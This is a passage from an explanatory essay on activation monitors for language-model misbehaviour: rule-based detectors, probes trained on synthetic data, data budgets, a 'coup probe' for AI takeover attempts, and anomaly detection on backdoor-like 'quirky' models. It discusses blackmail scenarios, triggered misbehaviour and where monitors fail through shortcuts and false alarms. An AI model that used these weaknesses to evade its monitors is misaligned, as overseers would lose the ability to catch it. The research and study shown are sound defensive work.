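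More abstract concepts such as hate are harder to define by hand, because the same slur can appear in an insult and in a history lesson. For these concepts, Helff and colleagues fit a small decision tree to labelled tokens. The tree can learn to require several features together, or to exclude cases where another feature is present. GAVEL's rules can also exclude cases by using NOT, but none of the nine rules does.

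Learning a combination requires examples of the behaviour, though perhaps not many. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, the earlier approximation gave an AUROC of 0.82 for activations with 1,000 entries and classes 5 standard deviations apart. Training on 23 element scores instead loses some information, because the elements don't express everything in the activations, but it leaves far fewer weights to estimate. If the classes are still 3 standard deviations apart, the AUROC rises to about 0.94. If the separation drops below about 2.15 standard deviations, the developer would do better to train on the activations directly. Without examples of the new behaviour, a developer can't check whether the elements capture enough of it.

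A person who writes a rule can leave out details that a few known examples happen to share, such as the demand for gift cards in three tax scams. But the rule may not fit the harm. GAVEL's rule for election propaganda is "create content" AND "electoral politics", which on its face covers a neutral article about how to register to vote. When Rozenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 their definitions, it flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations. It flagged none without the definitions, but it also missed more of the propaganda.

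GAVEL itself applied the same rule but flagged only 1% to 2% of those harmless conversations. Its detectors for "create content" and "electoral politics" may therefore respond to something narrower than their names suggest. That narrowness helped in the test, but it weakens one of the main arguments for written rules, that people can read them and know what the monitor will catch.

### Acts or situations?

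Composition also assumes that each detector responds to its own part wherever that part occurs. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors meant to judge whether a case breaks a given rule. Deleting the rule or swapping it for an unrelated one left accuracy unchanged for every guard model tested and for an activation probe, because the detectors were responding to the scenario. GAVEL avoids this particular failure because an ordinary program applies the rule after the detector has run, so changing the rule changes the alarms.

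The same failure could still occur in the individual elements. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether three methods, including probes, can identify a harmful act before the model commits it. They report negative results for all three across three families of models, including in a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. GAVEL has the easier task of monitoring text as the model produces it, but a probe for a step in a model's thinking is useful largely because it might give a warning before the act.

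If the threat detector responds to scams in general, "threaten AND taxation" combines a scam detector with a tax detector. It would do well on tax scams and badly on a new behaviour that involves threats in some other setting. Rozenfeld and colleagues found tokens with several elements active at once in 54% of the misuse dialogues that GAVEL detected. They take this as a sign that GAVEL can separate elements that occur together, but several detectors responding to the same situation would produce the same pattern.

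GAVEL's training data may encourage this. Each sample counts as positive for one element and negative for the other 22, so "You will regret this unless you pay me" is a negative example of telling someone to send money. The threat detector learns to distinguish threats from flattery and tax talk, but the training data includes no angry complaints or good-faith warnings, which would be its matched negatives. The related harmless conversations in the tests are closer to matched negatives, but the published false positive rates are for whole rules, so when a tax conversation raises no alarm, either detector could be the reason. Testing the threat detector alone, on tax conversations with and without threats and on threats unrelated to scams, would show whether it detects threats or the scam context.

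## Can synthetic examples replace the missing real ones?

GAVEL trained its detectors on texts written by GPT-4.1, and most activation monitors now start from similar synthetic data. A developer describes a behaviour to a language model, asks for examples with and without it, and trains a probe on the results. If nobody has recorded the behaviour, the language model has only the description to work from, and the developer has no real examples to compare with its output.

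### Shortcuts in the wording

The most obvious danger with synthetic examples is that a probe trained on them can learn to recognise particular words and nothing else. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues ran into this problem in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*. They wanted examples of high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the two kinds could be told apart by particular words, so they divided the work into steps.

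1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given subject, group of people and type of harm. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is discharging untreated waste into the sea, while another teacher notices that pupils are losing interest in a compost project.
2. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two messages that people in those situations might send, keeping them as similar as it could. The researchers varied the language, length, tone and style.
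3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence. The researchers dropped messages with a rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a classifier that only counts words, and removed messages containing the words that gave the most away.

The resulting training set had about 8,000 messages, and the word-counting classifier could still label 88.9% of them correctly. Its best clues included "emergency" and "crisis" for high stakes and "minor" and "simple" for low stakes. Such words also caused mistakes in the finished probe. It flagged a message about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes misled it in serious situations.

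The probe had learned more than vocabulary, though. McKenzie and colleagues tested it on six outside datasets, including medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, tool-use transcripts and social media posts about mental health. Conversations in one dataset averaged 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the synthetic data. The probe did far better on the outside data than a word-counting classifier trained on the same synthetic messages.

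The probe also did much worse on outside data than on new synthetic messages, with a mean AUROC of 0.916 instead of more than 0.99. If scores are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a recall of about 83% at a false positive rate of 1%. The actual recall on outside data was only 43%. Someone who tested the probe only on synthetic messages would therefore have expected about twice the recall it delivered.

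Even these tests were somewhat favourable to the probe. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the outside data, and the researchers again discarded cases it found ambiguous. When they labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o about 87% of the time and with each other about 78%. They also had real development samples from four of the six datasets, which they used to compare probe designs. On the two datasets without development samples, the probe beat all but one of the language models it was compared with on attempts to elicit harmful answers, but lost to nearly all of them on the mental health posts.

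Further training on 32 labelled real conversations raised the mean AUROC of a probe already trained on the synthetic messages from 0.91 to 0.94. A probe trained only on those 32 conversations did much worse. The synthetic messages still improved the result when the researchers had 256 real conversations. Training on the synthetic messages first and the real conversations afterwards worked slightly better than mixing them.

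### How many synthetic examples does a probe need?

High stakes may be an easy subject for this method, since language models' training data contains a great deal about emergencies. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared high stakes with two other subjects, whether a reply could harm a person and whether it follows the user's instruction. The tests used 6,462 conversations in fourteen sets, with four sets for high stakes, four for harm and six for instructions.

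Each test set represents one kind of conversation within its class. The instruction sets, for example, cover:

- refusing a harmless request for no good reason
- giving the answer a stereotype suggests instead of the one the context supports
- answering an earlier question again from an outdated document
- contradicting a passage that the user supplied
- exaggerating what a text says
- repeating an earlier answer in a chat when the user has asked something new

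Four language models each wrote 600 training conversations per class from a general prompt and another 600 from a detailed prompt. The general prompt contained a definition and one example for each label, and the detailed prompt also described every kind in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws at each size. The main probes read layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT and pooled the tokens with a softmax-weighted average.

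For comparison, Checkervarty trained the same probes on real development samples from the same sources as the test sets. The table gives the mean AUROC, with the synthetic results averaged over the four language models that generated the data.

| Class | General prompt, 590 samples | Detailed prompt, 80 | Detailed prompt, 590 | Real, 80 | Real, largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 (590) |
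| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 (170) |
| Instruction following | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.97 (300) |

For high stakes, 80 synthetic conversations from a detailed prompt worked about as well as 80 real ones. For instruction following, 590 synthetic conversations gave a lower AUROC than the 0.88 from 110 real ones. The real samples had an advantage because they matched the test sets in style and setting, but they weren't recordings of a deployed model going wrong. The unjustified refusals, for instance, are templates attached to harmless questions, and the exaggerated answers come from texts that a language model had rewritten. Failures in deployment would probably vary more.

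The synthetic probes also used some real data. Training made up to 200 passes through the examples, and Checkervarty used early stopping, which keeps the version of the probe that does best on a separate set. That set consisted of labelled real development samples: 1,908 for high stakes, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following. Hundreds of real samples were therefore used to select even a probe trained on ten synthetic conversations, so these results don't show how a probe would perform if its developer had no real data.

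For the probes trained on real samples, Checkervarty used a synthetic set to decide when to stop training. Those probes reached the high AUROCs in the last column, so synthetic data is evidently good enough for that purpose. Nobody has shown that, for these classes, synthetic data can be used both to train a probe and to decide when to stop.

The detailed prompt also required knowledge that a developer might lack, because Checkervarty based it on how the test sets were built. The general prompt is closer to what someone who has never seen the behaviour in use could write. On instruction following, it led to an average AUROC of 0.71 even with 590 samples.

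### The half-gain size

To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC after training on $n$ samples. $L$ is the level at which the curve starts, $U$ the level it approaches with more and more data, and $k$ determines how steeply it rises. The remaining number, $m$, is the half-gain size. When $n = m$, the fraction $n/m$ is 1, the denominator is 2, and the probe has made exactly half of its possible gain.

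The median half-gain size $m$ was 22 samples for high stakes and for harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. For example, if two curves both rise from an AUROC of 0.5 towards 0.95 with $k = 1$, the curve with $m = 22$ reaches about 0.85 after 80 samples and 0.93 after 590, while the curve with $m = 164$ reaches about 0.65 and 0.85.

A small half-gain size shows only that a probe gets halfway to its final performance quickly. That performance can still be poor, so a developer has to estimate it separately.

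The monitored class and the test set together accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in log half-gain size. The language model that wrote the data, the monitored model and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. Instruction following also needed the most data on two of three smaller models, while on the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, the probes barely learned to detect it.

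For a hard class, the choice of writer can matter more than that average suggests. With 590 detailed instruction samples, the probe's AUROC was 0.93 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote them and 0.71 when Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B did. Llama-3.3-70B was the best writer with 80 samples. Finding out which writer to use requires labelled test cases.

The half-gain sizes are rough. Each fit estimates four parameters from about seven points, and for a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for $m$ spans more than a factor of ten. The medians also leave out 68 flat curves, 49 of which belong to instruction sets that never improved the probe, so the figure of 164 describes only cases in which synthetic training worked to some extent.

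### Why some classes need more data

Instruction following has six kinds in these tests and the other classes have four, which might explain a need for somewhat more data but not a sevenfold difference. To find the reason, Checkervarty trained three probes for each kind and compared them with three statistics. The probes were trained on different data: one on samples of that kind only, one on the whole mixed set, and one on the mixed set with that kind removed.

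$$R = \frac{m_{\text{whole set}}}{m_{\text{own kind}}}, \qquad G = \frac{\text{gain in AUROC without the kind}}{\text{gain in AUROC with the whole set}}$$

$R$ is the number of mixed samples needed to match the benefit of one sample of the right kind. If a sample of any kind helps the probe detect every kind equally well, $R$ is 1. If training on one kind doesn't help the probe detect any other, and a set contains $K$ kinds in equal numbers, only one sample in $K$ is useful and $R$ is about $K$. $G$ is the share of the gain that remains when the developer leaves the right kind out. $T$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others in the same set, so 0.5 means no transfer and 1 means perfect transfer.

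The table gives the medians, with half-gain sizes in samples.

| Class | Samples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, whole set | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Synthetic | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | Synthetic | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful replies | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
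| Instruction following | Synthetic | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

(The values of $R$ are medians of the separate ratios, so they can differ from the ratio of the two medians beside them.)

In every class, a probe needs few samples to learn a single kind, with a median half-gain size of 7 to 11 on synthetic data. The classes differ in how well training on one kind transfers to others. A probe trained to recognise high stakes in medical reports largely recognises them in doctor–patient conversations too, but one trained on replies that contradict a document is much less able to recognise replies that answer an earlier question. On synthetic data, instruction following needs about ten times as many mixed samples as the other two classes, but only 1.6 times as many samples of the kind being detected. Checkervarty calculates that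 the lack of transfer accounts for 79% of this gap on synthetic data and 66% on real data, measured on a logarithmic scale.

$G$ is most relevant to a behaviour that nobody has anticipated. With real samples, leaving one kind out of an instruction set reduced the probe's gain on that kind by about half. For example, an AUROC that would otherwise have risen from 0.5 to 1 would reach only about 0.75. For high stakes, leaving out a kind reduced the gain by only about 5%.

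Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real unjustified refusals did little better than chance on the other instruction failures, yet probes trained on the other failures kept 85% of their gain on refusals. $T$ measures how well a probe trained on one kind detects the others. A developer worried about a missing kind needs the reverse measurement, from a probe trained on the known kinds and tested on the one left out. Checkervarty also calculated a version of this, training on each of the other kinds in turn, and the three classes came out in the same order as with $T$.

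The closeness of two classes' directions, given earlier as the reason a probe for one detects the other, doesn't fully explain these results. Checkervarty found that the directions of different kinds were about equally far apart in all three classes, although transfer was much better for high stakes. Uneven variation in the activations or differences in signal strength, both discussed earlier, could explain this. Comparing directions therefore can't replace testing a probe on another kind.

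### A data budget

The same study offers a rule for estimating $R$ from a test of transfer, with no need to trace any learning curves. It draws a straight line between the two extremes, from $R = 1$ at perfect transfer to $R = K$ at none:

$$\hat R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

Multiplying the result by the half-gain size of a single kind gives the half-gain size of the whole set. Most developers will want more than half of the possible gain, though. Solving the formula for the learning curve shows that a share $q$ of the gain takes

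$$n_q = m\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/k}$$

samples. For 90% of the gain, $q/(1-q)$ is 9, so the developer needs nine times the half-gain size if $k = 1$ and three times if $k = 2$.

Suppose a class has six kinds, and a probe trained on one kind does no better than chance on the others. Then $T = 0.5$ and $\hat R = 1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 6$. If a single kind has a half-gain size of 17 samples, the budget is as follows.

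| Share of the possible gain | Steepness | Total samples | Samples per kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any | 102 | 17 |
| 90% | k = 2 | 306 | 51 |
| 90% | k = 1 | 918 | 153 |

If the kinds were perfect substitutes for one another, $\hat R$ would be 1, and the totals would be 17, 51 and 153. The real instruction samples came closest to the middle row, with an AUROC of 0.97 after 300 samples.

The rule predicted $R$ to within a factor of two for twelve of the fourteen test sets on real samples, but for only eight of thirteen on synthetic ones. A developer with no real examples can apply it only to synthetic ones, where it can be far too optimistic. For synthetic instruction data, the median $T$ of 0.80 gives an $\hat R$ of 3.0. With 11 samples per kind, that implies a half-gain size of 33 for the whole set, but the measured median was 117. Synthetic kinds may seem more alike than real ones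 because the same language model wrote them all. Assuming that the kinds don't substitute for one another is therefore safer, but for these data even that gives a half-gain size of only 66.

$T$ also does not predict which kind within a class will need the most data. Among the instruction sets, $T$ was almost uncorrelated with the half-gain size.

Writing a thousand short conversations costs little, so saving a few hundred samples may not matter, though it matters more if people have to check the labels. In practice, the choice of which kinds to list matters more than the number of samples. For a class like instruction following, a thousand more samples of the listed kinds will do little to help a monitor detect a kind that is missing from the list.

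### More samples or better samples?

Adding more synthetic data doesn't fix all of its shortcomings. When Checkervarty trained on real samples of the right kind, the fitted curves approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. With synthetic samples of the right kind, they levelled off at 0.96 for harmful replies, 0.95 for high stakes and only 0.84 for instruction following. The language models' examples resembled the real failures in some respects but not others.

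Prompting sometimes produced very few of the requested examples. The detailed prompt asked for plain, accurate answers about a text as well as exaggerated ones, but each synthetic set contained only one to eight plain, accurate answers with the positive label, meaning that the reply follows the instruction. That was too few to train a probe on this kind of answer alone.

Better descriptions can improve performance. Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read the samples from six of the test sets and write five prompts for each set. The choice of prompt changed the final AUROC by as much as 0.23 for the set in which a chatbot repeats its earlier answer, but by only 0.01 for the similar set with documents. This method needs real examples for the language model to read, and here those included the test data, so the results are probably better than a developer could expect.

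Another approach is to look for a probe's mistakes. In Checkervarty's version, one language model tries to write conversations that the probe will misjudge, and a second model judges them. The successful attempts are added to the training data, each with a minimally edited twin that has the opposite label. When both models were told which kinds would be tested, ten rounds raised the AUROC by 0.12 for instruction following and by 0.05 for high stakes, but by less than 0.01 for harmful replies. In every class, the best set written from an ordinary prompt did at least as well.

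Two methods that need fewer resources did not reliably help. Combining examples from several language models helped with high stakes, made no difference for harmful replies, and often did worse on instruction following than using the best single model. Removing the examples whose labels were easiest to guess from their words made no difference on average. McKenzie and colleagues had relied on a similar filter, but they combined it with paired situations and varied styles, and the pairing may have helped more than the filter. Checkervarty also tested the filter on data from the search for mistakes, where every success already had a similarly worded counterpart.

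### Acts the model has never committed

In all these examples, the text came from a source other than the monitored model. For some behaviours there is no alternative, because the model has never done what its developer fears. In 2023, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a "coup probe", which would warn that an AI was attempting a catastrophic act such as seizing control of its developer's computers. People would write examples of such attempts, for instance by planting a serious backdoor in code and exploiting it. The probe would then learn from the model's activations as it processed these texts.

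Redwood tried the idea on a milder behaviour, giving advice on how to commit theft. It trained a probe on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 ordinary exchanges and 43 pieces of theft advice written by another model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught all 46 new pieces of advice. It also worked when a jailbreak made Llama give the advice itself. However, the ordinary exchanges were easy to tell apart from theft advice, so the test doesn't show that the probe could distinguish a thief's question from a security guard's.

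The main concern in the proposal was that a probe might learn to recognise takeover attempts written by humans but miss an AI's own. Redwood hoped the probe would still pick up enough of the underlying idea, and guessed it had roughly a 50% chance of catching the first real attempt.

The small trivia experiment on Qwen2.5, described earlier, tested how much a few real examples would add. When the probe read only the start of each reply, ten real examples beat a set of more than 600. A probe that read whole replies needed no real positive examples because it could detect the pasted phrase.

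The experimenter also tested a less obvious behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B was told to answer questions correctly unless they contained a trigger, and then to answer confidently but wrongly. The synthetic positives were wrong answers produced by an explicit instruction. A probe was trained on these and on normal answers, using final-layer activations from the whole answer. It perfectly separated the triggered wrong answers from normal ones, which the experimenter had expected only for the fixed phrase.

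In every setting where the synthetic examples gave less than perfect results, replacing a few of them with real ones improved the results modestly. Part of that improvement may come from the trigger, which appeared in the question for every real positive and for none of the normal replies. A probe could therefore learn to detect the trigger's effect on the activations instead of the bad behaviour, and misbehaviour outside the experiment has no such trigger. The experiment also used models that had been told to misbehave, and a model that misbehaves without being told to could be in a different internal state.

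The test with the pasted phrase also suggests that developers can check an artificial example without any real cases, by finding where in the text something first distinguishes the behaviour. The example is useful only at tokens where the model has already processed that part. If it comes at the end of the text, the example can't be used to train a monitor to give an early warning.

### Activations from the original run

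Off-policy training would fail if the evidence of misbehaviour existed only in the activations of the run where the misbehaviour occurred. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They showed four models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, with a hint from the user about which answer to give. They ran each anecdote with and without the hint to see whether the hint changed the model's answer.

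A monitor then had to determine this using only the run with the hint. It was more powerful than an ordinary probe, using a small set of LoRA weights that switched on after the conversation ended to answer a yes-or-no question about it from the model's computations at every layer. The researchers trained separate monitors on the original runs and on three altered versions, all to predict what had happened in the original runs.

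| What the monitor had access to | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same text, combined into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same conversation, with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrased anecdote | 0.87–0.91 |

Access to the original run gave a clear but small advantage over the best altered version. The advantage was at most 0.014, and for Gemma-4-12B it was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the evidence remained when the model reread the same words in a different format.

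Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC more, by 0.07 to 0.10. One reason is that rewording changed whether the hint affected the model's behaviour in about 14% to 16% of the anecdotes used in training. On test anecdotes where this happened, all the monitors did worse, but the one trained on original runs often had a larger lead than it did overall.

These results don't show that invented examples can replace real ones. Every label came from something the model had actually done, and each monitor trained on roughly 7,000 to 8,000 examples. Oldfield and colleagues also tested each monitor on the same version of the text it had trained on, so they did not measure how well a monitor trained on altered text would work on original runs. The models gave one-word answers without reasoning first, and longer tasks might leave more evidence in the original run.

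The most useful finding for a developer with a handful of real incidents is that an incident saved only as text can still supply a training example, as long as the developer has the same model and the exact wording. The researchers had saved only the text of each run, and they recreated the model's internal state by processing the same tokens again. In a check on Qwen3-14B, monitors trained this way did almost as well as monitors trained on live runs. A reworded copy needs a new label, because the model might not have misbehaved in response to it.

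## Can a monitor flag behaviour without any example of it?

Someone has to think of a behaviour before they can create even a synthetic example of it. Developers fit an anomaly detector only to normal activations, so in principle it can catch behaviour that nobody has imagined. But those activations contain no information about how bad behaviour differs from anything else unusual.

### Two ways to describe what is normal

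The Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in units of ordinary variation, also takes account of how entries vary together. Suppose activations have only two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the entries usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{x^2 - 1.6\,xy + y^2}{0.36}$$

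where $s$ is the distance of the activation $(x, y)$ from the mean. The activation (2, 2) has a distance of √(1.6/0.36), or about 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of √(14.4/0.36), or about 6.3. On an ordinary ruler both are 2.8 from the mean, and neither has an entry that is very unusual by itself. But a high first entry normally comes with a high second entry, so (2, −2) is an odd combination. If normal activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 1% of them have a distance above 3.03. A monitor with that threshold would flag (2, −2) and accept (2, 2).

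In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) describe normal activations more simply, using boxes that give a minimum and a maximum for every neuron. They cluster each class's correctly classified training images by activation and build a box for each cluster. In their example, one class has the activations (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39), so its box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigned a new image to that class, the monitor would accept an activation of (0.03, 0.35) and flag (0.2, 0.35).

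A box doesn't capture how entries vary together. If the normal activations in the earlier example included (2.3, 2.5) and (−2.4, −2.1), a single box around them would contain (2, −2) as well as (2, 2). Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which also limit how each pair of entries can combine and could exclude (2, −2). On handwritten digits, boxes at four layers detected more new classes and raised fewer false alarms than octagons at one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The extra layers may explain part of the boxes' advantage.

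Henzinger and colleagues tested detection by training classifiers on some of the classes in four image collections and running them on all the classes. Rejecting images on which the network had low confidence worked poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because it tended to have high confidence on unfamiliar images too. The boxes did better, but on traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the researchers had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

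When they also built the boxes from the test images of known classes, the false alarms necessarily disappeared, since a box contains every example used to build it. But the larger boxes often detected the new classes almost as well as before.

The last hidden layers of these networks had only 40 or 84 neurons. Each additional entry gives a normal input another chance to fall outside the box. If a box covers $n$ examples and $d$ entries vary independently, a new normal example falls inside it with probability

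$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d$$

A monitor can flag behaviour without any example of it by recording the range of each activation entry across normal examples, then flagging any activation with an entry outside its range. If entries were independent, a monitor built from 1,000 normal examples would correctly pass about 85% of new normal activations with 84 entries, but less than 0.1% with the 3,584 entries in one of Gemma-2-9b's activations. Real entries are correlated, which makes the problem less severe, and a developer can widen the ranges or monitor fewer entries.

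### The cost of having no examples

High dimensions also make the Mahalanobis distance less sensitive. Suppose that normal activations vary independently in $D$ directions with a standard deviation of 1, and that a bad behaviour shifts their average by $\Delta$. The squared distance of a normal activation has mean $D$ and variance $2D$. For the bad behaviour the mean is $D + \Delta^2$ and the variance $2D + 4\Delta^2$, so approximately

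$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{D + \Delta^2}}\right)$$

The AUROC is about 0.65 with $D$ = 1,000 and $\Delta$ = 5, the values used earlier for probes with few examples. Under the same assumptions, a difference-of-averages probe with 1,750 negatives reaches about 0.71 with one positive example and 0.82 with three. So even one real example is worth using if future cases resemble it.

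The anomaly detector does worse because it adds up variation in all 1,000 directions, when only one of them matters. If a developer could reduce the activations to 32 numbers without losing any of the shift, the AUROC would rise to about 0.95.

### Alice, Bob and hard questions

Testing an anomaly detector requires a model that misbehaves in a way the researchers can verify but the detector's training data doesn't reveal. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. For example, the rule might be to say that a city has more than 30,000 people if it is in one of the ten most populous countries. The model's answers to prompts containing Bob are therefore sometimes correct even though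 the rule is faulty.

The researchers fitted their detector to Alice's prompts from the easiest quarter of each dataset, then tested whether it could tell Bob's prompts from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors. People can check the answers to easy questions and use the honest ones as a reference set, but they most need a detector for questions they can't check. Because both groups of test questions are hard, a detector also can't succeed just by flagging difficulty.

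Mallen and colleagues reduced the activations to a short list of numbers. They trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers to easy questions, joined the probes' outputs into one vector, and computed its Mahalanobis distance. With the best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over eleven datasets and was close to 1 on most of those where the model had clearly learned Bob's rule.

These results probably overstated how well the detectors worked, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by responding to the name alone. The research group EleutherAI, which had worked on the original study, replaced the two names with a group of Alice-like names and a group of Bob-like names. The reference set used four Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others from each group. Detection became harder on most tasks, and much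 harder on many.

### Detecting the first case or learning from many

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used the varied names to compare many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Mechanistic" means that the detector looks for unusual processing inside the model instead of unusual text. The main inputs to the detectors were:

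- activations, either as they are or converted into sparse autoencoder features
- attribution, the estimated effect on the model's yes-or-no answer of changing each attention head's output, for instance by replacing it with its average
- probe shift, the estimated effect of such changes on a probe that predicts the model's answer
- the score of a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, inspired by Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

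They scored most of these by Mahalanobis distance or by local outlier factor, which compares a new example's isolation with that of its nearest neighbours in the reference set. For autoencoder features, one score was the number of active features that had never appeared in the reference set.

Johnston and colleagues also distinguished two settings. An online detector has only the reference set, so it has to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. This corresponds to problems where the first case could do serious damage. An offline detector also has the test examples, without labels showing which are anomalous. This corresponds to collecting anomalies as they arise and using them to make later ones less frequent.

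The table gives the AUROC averaged over tasks.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Misconception probe | Online | 0.64 | not reported |
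| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The quantum entropy score first rescales the activations so that the reference set varies equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test examples vary most and combines the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance. This works because a group of similar anomalies adds variance along the direction that separates it from normal examples. If a share $\pi$ of the test examples is anomalous and shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations, the added variance is $\pi(1-\pi)\delta^2$.

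With half the examples anomalous and $\delta$ = 3, the variance more than triples, from 1 to 3.25. With ten anomalies in a million examples, it rises to only 1.00009. Anomalies were common in Johnston and colleagues' test sets, so a developer who monitors ordinary traffic for a rare behaviour should expect a much smaller benefit from the offline method. EleutherAI also points out that collecting anomalies may not help if each one is a new type, whereas Bob has only one faulty rule per task.

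The online detectors' performance varies greatly between tasks, so the next table gives their average and best AUROC on each one. An asterisk marks cases where the model had failed to learn Bob's rule.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
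| Modular addition | 0.88* | 1.00* | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic with both models. On the other tasks, Llama's results look much worse than Mistral's, partly because Llama had no faulty behaviour to detect on three of them. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but Llama's averages in the first table match the task results only if those three tasks are included. Leaving them out raises Llama's average for the local outlier factor on activations from 0.76 to 0.84. Mistral still does better, averaging 0.94 to Llama's 0.83 on the six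 tasks where both models have results for this detector and Llama had learned the rule.

Changing the score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from counting new autoencoder features. The separation between Alice's and Bob's activations mattered more. Johnston and colleagues measured it by dividing the squared distance between their average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. This roughly matches the formula above, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62 at a ratio of 0.01 and 0.999 at 0.1 for these models' 4,096-entry activations.

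### Unusual but harmless

An anomaly detector can raise an alarm because a user writes in an unfamiliar style, asks a harder question or starts a new kind of task. This may be why the robot monitor described earlier did much worse on new tasks. The science questions had a similar problem, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Alice's normal answers in the test were therefore as unfamiliar as Bob's. On Mistral, the online detectors averaged 0.52, barely better than chance.

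Results on the quirky models also show that a detector can pick out Bob's prompts without detecting errors. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where their answers differ. It therefore flagged Bob at least as reliably when his rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one.

The method is arguably meant to flag a model that is right for the wrong reason, since that model may be wrong next time. But on modular addition, the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations separated Bob-like from Alice-like prompts with an AUROC of 0.999, even though the model had not learned to follow Bob's rule. The detector was presumably responding to the names, or to how fine-tuning had changed their representation, and not to faulty reasoning.

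The most obvious remedy for false alarms is to train the monitor on more varied normal data. Henzinger and colleagues argue that a false alarm on a known class means the monitor needs more training examples, and their results with enlarged boxes suggest that adding them need not reduce detection much. However, developers can only add data that already exists, and it may not cover the next harmless change in how people use a model. Another remedy is to have a person review each alarm before treating it as a verdict, which is practical only if alarms are rare.

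### Harmful but normal inside

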